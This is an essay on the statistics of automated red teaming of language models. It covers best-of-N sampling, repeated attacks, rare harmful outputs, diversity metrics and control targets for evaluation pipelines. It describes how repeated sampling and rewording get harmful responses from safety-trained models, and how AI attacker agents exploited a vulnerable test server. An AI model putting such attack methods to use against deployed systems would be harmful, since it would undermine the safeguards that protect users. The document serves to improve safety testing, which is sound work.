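
*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* estimates a separate success rate for each attack. In its experiment, GPT-4o was the attacker, the target and the judge, and each of 384 attacks was sent 50 times. The success rates clustered near zero, with a second group of attacks that succeeded fairly often. A single try would have mislabelled some attacks in both groups.

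The experiment also tested whether the extra responses helped. An optimiser received pairs of similar attacks, one with a high success rate and one with a low rate, and rewrote the attacker's instructions to favour the more successful kind. These pairs improved the attacker more than pairs labelled by a single success or failure. This is evidence for repeating prompts during a search, although it comes from one simulated application.

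Repeating everything is expensive, however. The 384 attacks took 19,200 queries, which could have tried 19,200 different attacks once.

The spread of rates also makes it possible to predict what happens with more tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have resisted every attempt then shrinks according to

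share resisting N tries = share resisting n tries × (n/N)^α

where α here is a number that they estimate from the count of successes on each request. Suppose 40% of requests resist 100 tries and α is 0.4. After 1,000 tries, about 16% should still resist. If every request had the same success rate, the prediction would be 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. The difference arises because the requests that survive 100 tries are mostly the hard ones.

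Their method used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 1.25 according to its introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The fitted α applies only to one set of requests, one attacker and one judge, so a tester has to fit it again if any of these changes. They also found that the ranking of attack methods can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another with a single try but better with 15.

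### How much of the success belongs to the search

A search that tries 200 versions of a prompt also draws 200 responses, so it can find a failure even if no version makes failure more likely. If the original wording fails 2% of the time, 200 responses to it have a 98% chance of including at least one failure.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in several published attack methods. They ran the methods on 100 harmful requests against four open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and stored the prompt from every step. They then drew many responses to each stored prompt and compared the later prompts with the first. Only one method clearly and consistently improved its prompts, and a second improved them less. For the others, later prompts worked about as well as the first, which suggests that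 much of their success came from drawing another response at each step. One method began with handwritten templates that already worked well on two of the models, so it had little room to improve there.

Shifting some computation from improving prompts to drawing more responses raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points, with the same total computation. The ranking of the models also changed. Against one attack, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B on a single response but less safe over 50.

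One of their objectives rewards prompts that make the target's output more varied, because a wider spread of responses is more likely to include a harmful one. A badly designed novelty bonus also favors such prompts, but it does so by accident and the search wastes effort on them. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompts found with the variety objective succeeded on 29% of requests with one response each, compared with 37% for a standard objective. With 50 responses each, they succeeded on 84%, compared with 79%.

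These prompts did contribute something beyond repetition. Sending each unaltered request 50 times succeeded on only 46% of them, and sending each 1,000 times succeeded on 65%. The results from Beyer and colleagues are therefore a reason to compare each search method with plain repetition, but not to assume that repetition explains all of a method's success. A fair comparison samples as many responses to the original prompt as the search used in total.

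### Failures that appear once in thousands of responses

A serious objection to filtering out lucky failures is that an unstable failure may be the real risk. An attacker can keep trying until one attempt works, and a popular product gives ordinary users millions of chances to trigger a rare failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that if a model answers a million such queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million still produces about one harmful response daily.

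One study measured how many failures testers miss when they sample only one response per request. Five open models with safety training responded 10,000 times to each of 313 undisguised harmful requests at temperature 1.0.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
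| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many responses, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would produce a false alarm on 63% of requests. The Olmo result limits how much of the table such errors could explain. Only 17.9% of Olmo's requests had any flagged response, so if the errors were spread evenly, the judge wrongly flagged at most about 2 in 100,000 of its responses. At that rate, false alarms would account for at most about 18 of Llama 3.1 8B's 74 percentage points. The judge may err more often on one model's style of answer than on another's, but most of the effect is probably real.

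Ten thousand responses per prompt is far beyond most budgets, and even then the estimates are rough. Ten failures in 10,000 responses give a rate of 0.1%, with an interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues therefore tested importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the chance of rare events. They altered each model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sampled from the altered model, and gave each response a weight equal to

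probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

The average weight across all responses, with each safe response counted as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate. Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 responses and the altered one fails once in ten. If the alteration makes every harmful response 1,000 times as likely, each has a weight of 0.001. Five hundred responses from the altered model would include about 50 harmful ones, and the estimate would be 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.0001, which is the original model's true failure rate. Five hundred responses from the original model would contain no failures 95% of the time.

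In practice, the weights vary, and a few very large ones can ruin the estimate. To keep the altered model close to the original, the researchers either blended the two models' word probabilities or switched back to the original after the first part of the response. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests. The results generally agreed with the 10,000-response estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method needs access to the model's parameters, so developers and testers of open models can use it, but someone testing a hosted chatbot can't.

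Small changes in wording had a large effect on these rare failures. Another model reworded each of 309 requests 25 times, keeping the harmful meaning and making no attempt to trick the target. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst of the 25 rewordings. Picking the worst of 25 estimates could reintroduce the selection effect, but when sampled directly, the worst rewordings did produce harmful responses sooner.

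### How vehicle testers handle flaky results

Engineers who test self-driving software in simulators also disagree about whether to discard unstable failures. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran randomly generated driving tests ten times each in five combinations of simulator and driving software. They counted a test as flaky if it passed on some runs and failed on others. For the safety requirement with the most flaky tests in each combination, the share of tests that were flaky ranged from 1% to 74%.

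A newer study, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, found the same wide range. It ran 220 scenarios ten times each in the simulator CARLA, and 96 of them gave more than one outcome. In another simulator, MetaDrive, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios did. The driving software and scenarios also differed, so the simulators may not explain the whole gap. The details of the drive varied in all 220 CARLA scenarios, including the 124 that gave the same outcome every time. Collisions with other vehicles, which testers most need to get right, were among the results that varied most.

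Some researchers discard flaky tests, and Amini and colleagues cite *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2022) as an example. To see what this loses, Amini and colleagues watched videos of ten runs for each of 40 flaky tests. Only one test showed something physically impossible, in which the streets disappeared and the car left the ground. In the others, the car became unstable or small timing differences changed the outcome, so that the car hit a bicycle in one run and narrowly missed it in the next. They concluded that testers should investigate such failures.

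Re-running tests also found more failures. For one requirement, keeping the worst result from ten runs of each test found 611 failing tests, while single runs found 203. But the ten-run version used ten times as many simulations and counted a test as failing if any run failed, so some increase was inevitable.

Because simulations are slow, researchers trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number, were between 82% and 96%. Testers can then re-run only the tests predicted to be flaky. A red-teaming pipeline could similarly learn which topics give unstable responses, though nobody in these studies tried this on a language model.

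Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran each test on more than one simulator during the search and prioritized failures that occurred on all of them. On average, 70% of the failures they found occurred across simulators, compared with 47% for a single-simulator search.

This remedy applies only partly to chatbots. A driving simulator stands in for the road, so a collision caused by a simulator bug will never happen to a real driver. A chatbot's random choice of words is part of the product, and customers encounter it too. Requiring a second chatbot to fail in the same way would discard real faults in the first. Requiring agreement makes sense for the parts of a test that stand in for something else, such as a simulated customer, a mock booking system or the judge.

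It is also hard to see which part of a long test caused a failure. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) addresses this problem for a lift controller, a mobile robot and a robot arm. The method removes parts of a failing test one at a time and checks whether the failure remains. One run is enough for each check if the system is deterministic. Because these systems can behave differently from run to run, the method repeats each run, groups similar failures, and compares the shortened test's results statistically with the original's. Doing this for every cut was too slow, so faster versions accept promising cuts provisionally, validate them later, and go back if a cut removed the cause of the failure.

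The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the removed parts had added random effects. A tester might see the same benefit from cutting a twenty-turn conversation to the three turns that matter. But trying many cuts and keeping those that still produce the failure is another round of selection, so the tester needs to sample new responses to the shortened conversation before reporting its failure rate.

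### Twenty vulnerabilities or one base rate

The 20 lucky failures from the first pass are evidence for one finding, that the chatbot fails about 2% of the time on this kind of prompt. Listing them as 20 vulnerabilities would be a mistake, because any other 20 of the 990 weak prompts could have failed instead. They still belong in the report, because they are real responses that customers could receive.

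Together, the first-pass responses already give a good estimate of that rate for the group, although each one is poor evidence about its own prompt. Excluding the 8 or so confirmed prompts, there were about 20 failures in 992 responses, or 2.0%, with an interval from 1.2% to 3.1%.

Before reporting a single base rate, the tester should check that all the prompts share it. Suppose instead that 40 of the 990 prompts fail half the time and the other 950 never fail. The first pass would still produce about 20 failures. The five extra responses to each of those 20 prompts distinguish the two cases, because about 50 of the 100 responses would fail if only the 40 prompts could fail, and about 2 would fail if all 990 had the same failure rate. The large effect of rewording in Angell and colleagues' study is a good reason to make this check. An intermediate result, such as 15 failures in 100, means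 that the group is mixed and the tester should collect more responses.

Which finding matters more depends on how people use the product. If three customers a day type something like a strong prompt, which fails 80% of the time, two or three of them get a bad answer. If 5,000 customers a day ask ordinary questions with a 2% failure rate, 100 of them do. Prompts written by a search may not resemble what customers ask, so the failure rate for ordinary questions should come from a sample of real ones. If a determined attacker could exploit the failure, the number of tries the attacker can make matters more than the number of customers.

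The two findings also need different tests after a repair. If a developer fixes a strong prompt, ten safe responses in a row are convincing, because an unrepaired prompt would almost never produce them. A change in the base rate is much harder to check. If the developer blocks each of the 20 lucky prompts and the tester sends a slight rewording of each, all 20 rewordings will pass 67% of the time even if the chatbot is no safer. Showing that the rate has fallen from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 responses before the repair and another 2,300 after it.

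## Reporting diversity and testing the pipeline with control targets

After confirming a set of failures, a tester usually wants to report how varied they are. Most diversity metrics rise when the target's answers vary at random, so a search that found one fault in the airline's chatbot can score higher than a search that found ten.

### Distances and word overlap

A common measure of diversity is the mean distance between the embeddings of all the responses. Suppose one search sends the missed-flight question 200 times, and the answers have a noise variance of 0.20, which gives a mean squared distance of 0.40. Another search finds ten faults on different topics and collects 20 responses for each. If the topics are a squared distance of 0.30 apart and the noise variance is 0.02, the mean squared distance is only about 0.31, lower than for the repeated question. The noise-corrected distance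 described earlier would be zero for the repeated question and about 0.27 for the ten faults.

Word-overlap scores have the same weakness. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of n-word sequences. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences each text shares with the others, so a lower score means more variety. "You can have a full refund" and "We will return all your money" make the same promise but share no words, so they get the maximum Distinct-1 score of 1. "You can have a full refund" and "You cannot have a full refund" state opposite policies but score 0.58.

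*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) uses these scores, along with embedding distance, to argue that its sampling method uncovers distinct kinds of failure. It compares responses to the same query, then averages the scores over queries that drew at least two unsafe responses. The scores therefore measure how much a model's misbehavior varies across responses to one repeated request, not how many separate faults the model has.

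Length also affects these figures. Before any training in Tava's experiment, the average distance in meaning between attacks was about 0.25 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 for the longest third. Distinct-n also tends to fall as the amount of text grows, because common words recur. A tester should therefore calculate the noise floor from the same number of responses as the search's figure, and check that the lengths are similar.

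### Filled cells, clusters and unique paths

Noise can reverse the ranking of two methods when they are ranked by the share of cells they fill. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared random network distillation with SGCRL, which trains an agent to reach one goal and has no novelty bonus. In a four-room maze with 121 cells, random network distillation visited 82% of the cells and SGCRL visited 90%.

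They then added a noisy television to one room, in the form of an extra number that changed at random at every step. Each value counted as a different state, so the grid grew to 371 cells. Random network distillation now visited 91% of the cells (about 338) and SGCRL visited 36% (about 134). The maze still had only 121 positions, so at least 217 of random network distillation's 338 cells were positions it had already visited, with a different random number.

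Bastankhah and colleagues treat the lower figure as better. Random network distillation spent two to four times as much of its time in the noisy room as SGCRL did, although its success rate at reaching the goal fell only slightly more (about 11% against 8%). Someone who saw only the coverage figures would have picked the distracted agent as the better explorer. Counting only positions would have avoided this. Similarly, a red-teaming grid can use only descriptors that vary more between prompts than between repeats of one prompt.

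Comparisons between grids need a baseline too. Munshi and colleagues measured how far the archives of five models overlapped, dividing the number of cells that two models shared by the number that either had filled, and found overlaps from 0.48 to 0.69. Two runs against the same model can also produce an overlap in this range, so these figures alone don't show that the models have partly different weaknesses. For example, if each run filled a random 80% of the cells it could fill, two runs against the same model would share 64% of those cells and fill 96% between them, for an overlap of 0.67. A second run on each model is needed to show how much of the difference is between models.

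The number of clusters depends on how many failures the tester collected. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups a model's errors into clusters and finds that models with higher error rates have more clusters, with a correlation of 0.864. It presents this as evidence that the cluster count measures real diversity and is not an artefact of the search. But the correlation would also appear if every model had the same kinds of error. With 30 equally common kinds, 20 errors would fall into about 15 of them and 60 errors into about 26. Ecologists correct for this by comparing samples of equal size, a method called rarefaction. A tester can do the same by drawing 20 failures at random from each model, counting the clusters, and averaging over many draws.

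Counting the paths an agent takes inflates diversity even more. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models attack the same server 100 times each. The server had three deliberate weaknesses: a database flaw, a guessable password and an open file store. Erdem recorded each run's path as a sequence of phases, such as reconnaissance or attacking the web service. GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in 100 runs at temperature 0.3. It exploited all three weaknesses in 56 runs, and no two of those runs took the same path.

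Here the randomness comes from the attacker, but the count has the same problem. GPT-4o-mini's runs averaged 24 steps. With just two phases to choose from at each step, there would be almost 17 million possible sequences, so 100 random runs would almost certainly all differ. Length is only part of the explanation, because Qwen's runs were shorter than Gemini's but produced more unique sequences (69 against 48). The program that ran the attacks also affected the sequences by pushing the models to change phase when they got stuck.

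The 98 paths matter to a defender who hopes to recognise an attack by the order of its steps. The server's owner has three things to fix, and a hundred more runs would add more paths but nothing new to fix.

Faults in the test can also lower a diversity figure. Overloaded servers cut short 39 of Claude Sonnet 4's 100 runs, and 32 of these gave nearly the same short sequence, so Claude had only 28 unique paths. An earlier draft of the study had counted the server errors as safety refusals. Claude also ran at temperature 1.0 because the program did not send a temperature setting. Erdem found both problems by checking the logs and the code, and therefore does not compare Claude's diversity with the other models'.

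### How sequencing errors multiplied microbes

Biologists had the same problem when they began to count microbes by reading their genes. They read one gene from thousands of cells in a sample, group similar sequences, and count each group as a kind of microbe. Every reading error creates a slightly different sequence, much as every random choice of words creates a slightly different response.

In *Ironing out the wrinkles in the rare biosphere through improved OTU clustering*, Huse, Mark Welch and colleagues (2010) measured the inflation with samples whose contents they knew. The usual clustering method found 1,042 kinds in a sample from a single clone of the bacterium *E. coli*, which has two versions of the gene region they sequenced.

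| Sample | Kinds present | Usual method | Better alignment and clustering | With preclustering as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One *E. coli* clone | 2 | 1,042 | 277 | 88 |
| One *S. epidermidis* clone | 2 | 1,267 | 323 | 128 |
| 43 known gene fragments | 43 | 2,473 | 458 | 275 |

The error rate was below half a percent per letter, so reading errors were not the whole cause. When Huse and colleagues kept only sequences within about 3% of the true one, the usual method still found 129 kinds in the *E. coli* sample. That method used complete linkage, which adds a sequence to a cluster only if it is close to every member. Two copies with different errors can each be close to the original but too far from each other to share a cluster. When Huse and colleagues switched to average linkage, which uses the average distance to the members, and also compared sequences in pairs, they found exactly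 two kinds in the filtered data.

A tester who clusters responses faces the same choice. Two rambling versions of the same refund promise may each resemble the plain version but not each other, so complete linkage would tend to put them in separate clusters.

Preclustering starts from the most common sequences and merges in rare ones that differ by no more than 2%. It would work on responses too, but they should merge only if the judge has given them the same verdict. A response that drops the word "not" may differ from the common answer by one word in a hundred and still be the failure the tester is looking for.

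Even the best method added one or two false kinds for every thousand sequences, so larger samples looked more diverse. The share of rare kinds didn't reveal this inflation. In a sample from the human gut, the improved method lowered the count of kinds from 803 to 566, but the share seen only one to three times stayed at about 65%. Huse and colleagues could measure the inflation only because they had samples with known contents.

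### Estimating the kinds not yet seen

Testers may also want to know how many kinds of failure the search has missed. Ecologists estimate this from the rarest kinds they have seen. If many species turned up only once, there are probably many more that did not turn up at all. The Chao1 estimator puts this into a formula:

estimated kinds = kinds seen + f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once (singletons) and f₂ the number seen exactly twice (doubletons). Suppose a search has found 20 kinds of failure, including 4 singletons and 4 doubletons. The estimate is 20 + 16/8 = 22, so about two kinds remain to be found.

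Suppose that sampling noise adds ten spurious singletons, such as odd phrasings that the clustering did not merge. The search now appears to have seen 30 kinds, 14 of them once. The estimate becomes 30 + 196/8 = 54.5, an increase of 32.5 from ten false kinds, because the formula squares the number of singletons. Another version of the formula avoids division by zero by replacing the last term with f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)). *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used* (Deng, Umbach and Neufeld, 2024) describes this version as now widely preferred, but its estimate still rises by 27, from 21.2 to 48.2.

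*PCR Biases Distort Bacterial and Archaeal Community Structure in Pyrosequencing Datasets* reports that false kinds raised the observed count significantly and severely inflated the Chao1 estimate. Removing them improved the estimate when all the microbes were about equally common, but led to a severe underestimate when some were much rarer than others.

Deleting every singleton doesn't solve the problem. In the example, it would leave 16 kinds and no singletons, so the formula would estimate 16 kinds in total, fewer than the 20 real ones already found. Deng and colleagues call such results meaningless and note that popular software removes singletons by default before researchers apply the formula.

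Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, discard the singleton count and estimate it from the kinds seen two, three and four times. For large samples, their estimate is

estimated singletons = 4f₂² / (3f₃) − f₂f₃ / (2f₄)

If the example has 4 doubletons, 3 kinds seen three times and 2 seen four times, this gives 7.1 − 3.0 = 4.1 singletons instead of the 14 observed. Adding the estimated 4.1 to the 16 more common kinds and applying Chao1 gives about 22 again. A large gap between the estimated and observed singletons is a sign of noise.

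The correction relies on the other counts being accurate, but a noisy prompt that the search sends hundreds of times can produce the same odd answer two or three times. The correction is also unreliable when there are few data. With 2 doubletons, 6 kinds seen three times and 1 seen four times, it estimates about −5 singletons. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data*, which applies the method to insects, had to adjust it for this reason when samples were sparse. Most red-teaming runs find far fewer kinds than a survey of microbes or insects, so the correction will often be unusable.

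Software testers have used such estimators since *STADS* (2018) proposed treating a program's behaviours as species and each test as a sample. It recommends a variant, Chao2, when a single input can show several behaviours, as a long conversation with a chatbot can. Chao2 counts the samples in which each behaviour appears.

These formulas assume that the chance of meeting each kind stays constant, but that chance changes when the search learns. If the search settles on questions about refunds, it will soon stop finding singletons, and the estimate of what remains to be found will drop to almost nothing. Noise raises the estimate while narrowing lowers it, so even a plausible result may be wrong. A tester can avoid the effect of narrowing by freezing the attacker before collecting the sample.

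Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, plan to test 12 estimators of maximum coverage on artificial programs in which they know how much code is reachable. For real programs, they propose a check that doesn't require knowing this. They group the tests into 15-minute periods and then 60-minute periods, and see whether the estimate changes. It shouldn't, because the choice of period is arbitrary. A red-teaming tester could run the same check by grouping the same prompts into batches of 10 and then 40.

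A more modest goal is to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. As with the bins described earlier, this is roughly the share of failures that are singletons (the Good–Turing estimate). With 100 failures, the ten spurious singletons would raise it from 4% to 14%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) provides an upper limit on this chance that stays valid no matter when the tester stops. In its experiments, the limit also held when a rule counted a failure as new if its description was not similar enough to earlier ones. But the limit applies to whatever the rule counts as new, so if that includes a reworded refund promise, the limit will be correct but will include the chance of another rewording.

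### A model for measuring diversity

Tava's November 2026 study of attacker diversity is a good model for designing a diversity measurement. It compares a trained attacker with its untrained version, using a ratio called attack diversity retention. For each attacker, Tava calculated the mean distance between attacks on each request and added up these means, then divided the trained attacker's total by the untrained attacker's. A ratio of 0.75 means that the attacks have lost a quarter of their spread.

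Several choices make the ratio easier to interpret. Both versions of the attacker answered the same requests with the same temperature and random seeds. Tava compared attacks only with others on the same request, so a change in the mix of topics could not affect the result. The target ran at temperature 0, which kept most of its randomness out of the success scores.

Tava calculated paired confidence intervals for the ratio. It drew requests at random 2,000 times and recalculated the ratio each time, using the same draw for both versions. Some requests allow more varied attacks than others, but a draw with many of them raises both sums, so much of the variation between requests cancels out.

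Before training, Tava also defined what would count as a loss of diversity. The ratio and its whole 95% interval had to be below 0.75. To exclude attackers that had broken down, Tava also required a first-attempt success rate at least 10 percentage points above the starting level and no more than 5% invalid attacks.

| Training round | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 0.84 (0.77–0.93) | 0.79 (0.71–0.87) |
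| 8 | 0.67 (0.59–0.754) | 0.77 (0.69–0.88) | 0.79 (0.70–0.89) |
| 12 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. Run 1 missed it by 0.004 at round 8, and Tava reported this as a miss.

The attacks also grew longer, to about twice their original length in two of the runs, and longer attacks tend to be closer together. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final ratios rose to between 0.68 and 0.72, and all three intervals extended above 0.75. Some loss of diversity remains, but its size is less certain than the main result suggests. The attack-type labels also suggest narrowing, with hypothetical scenarios rising from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end. But the labels came from the same embedding model as the distances, so they are not independent evidence.

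Tava stopped training after seeing promising results, which can make intervals look too narrow. The study has no human check of whether the attacks use different strategies. It also measures the diversity of attacks, not failures, so an attacker could remain just as diverse while every attack exploited the same fault. Because the target always ran at temperature 0, the experiment can't show whether a noisier target would change how the attacker's range of attacks narrows.

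In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause of the narrowing. In the original setup, the target also trained, learning to refuse attacks that had worked. When Tava froze the target, the ratio fell to 0.496 after 12 attacker updates (two per round), compared with 0.891 when the target kept learning. Narrowing therefore does not depend on the target's training, and Tava concludes that a learning target delays it.

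The evidence for the delay is weak because each condition had only one run. In all three earlier runs, where the target also kept learning, the ratio had dipped below 0.75 by the twelfth update. So 0.891 is high for that setup, and part of the gap may be luck.

### Three control targets

A tester can measure how much a pipeline inflates its results by running it on targets with known answers. The three targets proposed below borrow this idea from Huse and colleagues' samples.

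| Control target | How it responds | What a sound pipeline should report |
|---|---|---|
| Cached | Stores its first response to each prompt and returns it whenever that prompt recurs | No new findings from repeating a prompt |
| Shuffled | Returns a random response from a fixed pool, whatever the prompt | One overall failure rate, and no failures caused by particular prompts |
| Planted | Fails in known ways, at known rates, on known types of prompt | The planted failures, each listed once |

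The cached target takes almost no extra work, because it reuses the real target's responses. If a search finds 30 kinds of failure on the live target and only 12 on the cached one with the same budget, varying responses to repeated prompts probably account for much of the difference. But like a fixed seed, the cached target can't reveal noise that enters through rewording, and a failure that first occurred by chance will recur in every re-test, so the tester should confirm findings on the live target.

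For the shuffled target, the tester collects perhaps 5,000 responses from the real target in advance. If 2% of them are failures, a search with 10,000 queries will find about 200 failures, none of them caused by the prompts. The earlier three-in-five check would very rarely pass a prompt with this failure rate, so the list of prompt-specific findings should almost always be empty. Any diversity figure from this run is what the pipeline reports when there is nothing to discover about the prompts.

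Responses from the pool will often be unrelated to the question, which could confuse a judge that sees both. The tester can reduce this problem by limiting the search to one topic and filling the pool with responses on that topic.

The planted target is a small program placed in front of a well-behaved model. When a question about a missed flight mentions a funeral, the program might promise a refund in 80% of its responses. It would pass all other questions on to the model. Suppose the tester plants 12 failures and the pipeline reports 40 findings, 11 of which each match a different planted failure. Recall, the share of planted failures that the pipeline found, is 11/12, or 92%. Precision, the share of findings that were planted failures, is 11/40, or 28%. With only 12 planted failures, the 95% interval for recall runs from 62% to almost 100%.

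The planted failures should occur at different rates, because common failures are much easier to find. If four of them occur 80% of the time when triggered, four 20% and four 2%, a search that tries each trigger once will see about four of the 12 failures. The tester should report recall separately for each rate.

The 29 unmatched findings could be lucky failures, mistakes by the judge or real faults in the underlying model. To separate these, the tester can turn off the planted faults and run the pipeline again. *ABSENTIA* (2026), which describes a tool for finding access-control faults in web applications, uses a similar control. It runs each tool on the faulty and repaired versions of an application, and counts a finding that persists after the repair as a false alarm. Because the tool is itself random, *ABSENTIA* repeats some tests five times and reports how often the tool detects a fault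 in a single run, in at least one of the five and in all five.

Someone other than the pipeline's designer should choose what to plant. *ROSA* (2025) tests a method of finding hidden backdoors in software. A researcher outside the project planted ten of the 17 backdoors, and the developers searched for those ten without knowing how they worked.

Matching findings to planted behaviors also needs care. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find known bugs in files from systems such as Linux. Its automatic checker sometimes confirmed a different bug and sometimes rejected a finding close to the right one, so people matched the findings by hand for the main scores. Having the control target log which planted behavior produced each response can remove most of this work.

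### An experiment to compare the bonuses

The control targets test a whole pipeline. To find out which bonus works best on a noisy target, researchers would need to test each family of bonus with each choice of what to compare, keeping everything else the same.

| Bonus | On the prompt | On one response | On a mixture of ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based | How often the search has used this strategy | How often this kind of response has occurred | How often a similar mixture has occurred |
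| Prediction-error | Random network distillation on the prompt's embedding | Error in predicting the verdict | Error in predicting the failure rate |
| Similarity-based | Distance to the nearest earlier prompts | Distance to the nearest earlier responses | Energy distance to the nearest earlier mixtures |

Each of the nine bonuses would run against the same open model, both at temperature 0 on a deterministic server and at temperature 1.0. Two baselines, a search with no novelty bonus and plain repetition of the starting prompts, would also run at both temperatures, for a total of 22 conditions.

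Each run would get 10,000 queries, including repeats. The search would use 8,000 of them, so a search with a novelty bonus on mixtures of ten responses could try only 800 prompts. The other 2,000 would provide 50 new responses for each of the run's 40 best candidates, at temperature 1.0 in every condition so that all findings are tested the same way. The score would be the number of confirmed, distinct failures. A failure counts as confirmed if the lower end of the interval for its failure rate is above the failure rate for ordinary prompts, and two failures count as distinct if their mixtures of responses differ by more than the noise floor.

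If noise misleads the search as this line of research suggests, raising the temperature should hurt bonuses on single responses the most and bonuses on prompts only a little. Bonuses on mixtures should also resist the noise, but may find less at both temperatures because they try fewer prompts. If bonuses on single responses lose no more than the others, the noisy-TV problem matters less for language models than it does in mazes.

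Temperature changes both how often the model fails and how much its responses vary, so either could cause a difference in results between temperatures. The planted target can separate the two causes because its designer can make the harmless part of each response more varied without changing the planted failure rates.

Five runs per condition would take 1.1 million queries, which is feasible on a small open model but may not be enough. The main comparison is whether raising the temperature reduces the number of confirmed failures more under one bonus than under another. If that number varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3, five runs give this comparison a standard error of about 2.7 failures, so only a difference of five or more would stand out. It would be better to start with two bonuses, similarity on prompts and similarity on single responses, and run each 20 times at each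 temperature. This takes 800,000 queries and halves the standard error.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Hong and colleagues compared prompt-level and response-level bonuses at one level of noise and did not re-test the successes. Hou and colleagues tested several families of bonus with and without noise, but in mazes and games. Flageat and Cully gave every method an equal budget and re-tested the results, but did so on simulated robots.

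### What a report must state

Some existing work already reports part of what a reader needs. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* has experts audit a sample of its findings to estimate the rate of false alarms. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* argues that a campaign can look successful if it reports only its best candidate, and asks for the number of attempts, candidates and validation calls, as well as the cost and the findings that matched the wrong bug. A red-teaming report that makes claims about diversity should state:

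- the target's version, temperature, standing instructions and tools, and the dates of the test
- the number of queries spent on searching, repeating and confirming, and the number of runs lost to errors
- what the novelty bonus compared, and what a finding needed to enter or leave the archive
- the rule for treating two failures as the same kind, and how many kinds appeared only once
- each diversity figure next to its noise floor, calculated from the same number of responses
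- for each confirmed failure, the number of fresh responses, the number that failed and the interval
- for each attack success rate, whether it counts attempts, prompts or goals, and how many tries each one had
- the judge's rate of false alarms, from a check by people
- the results on the control targets, and how much they varied between runs
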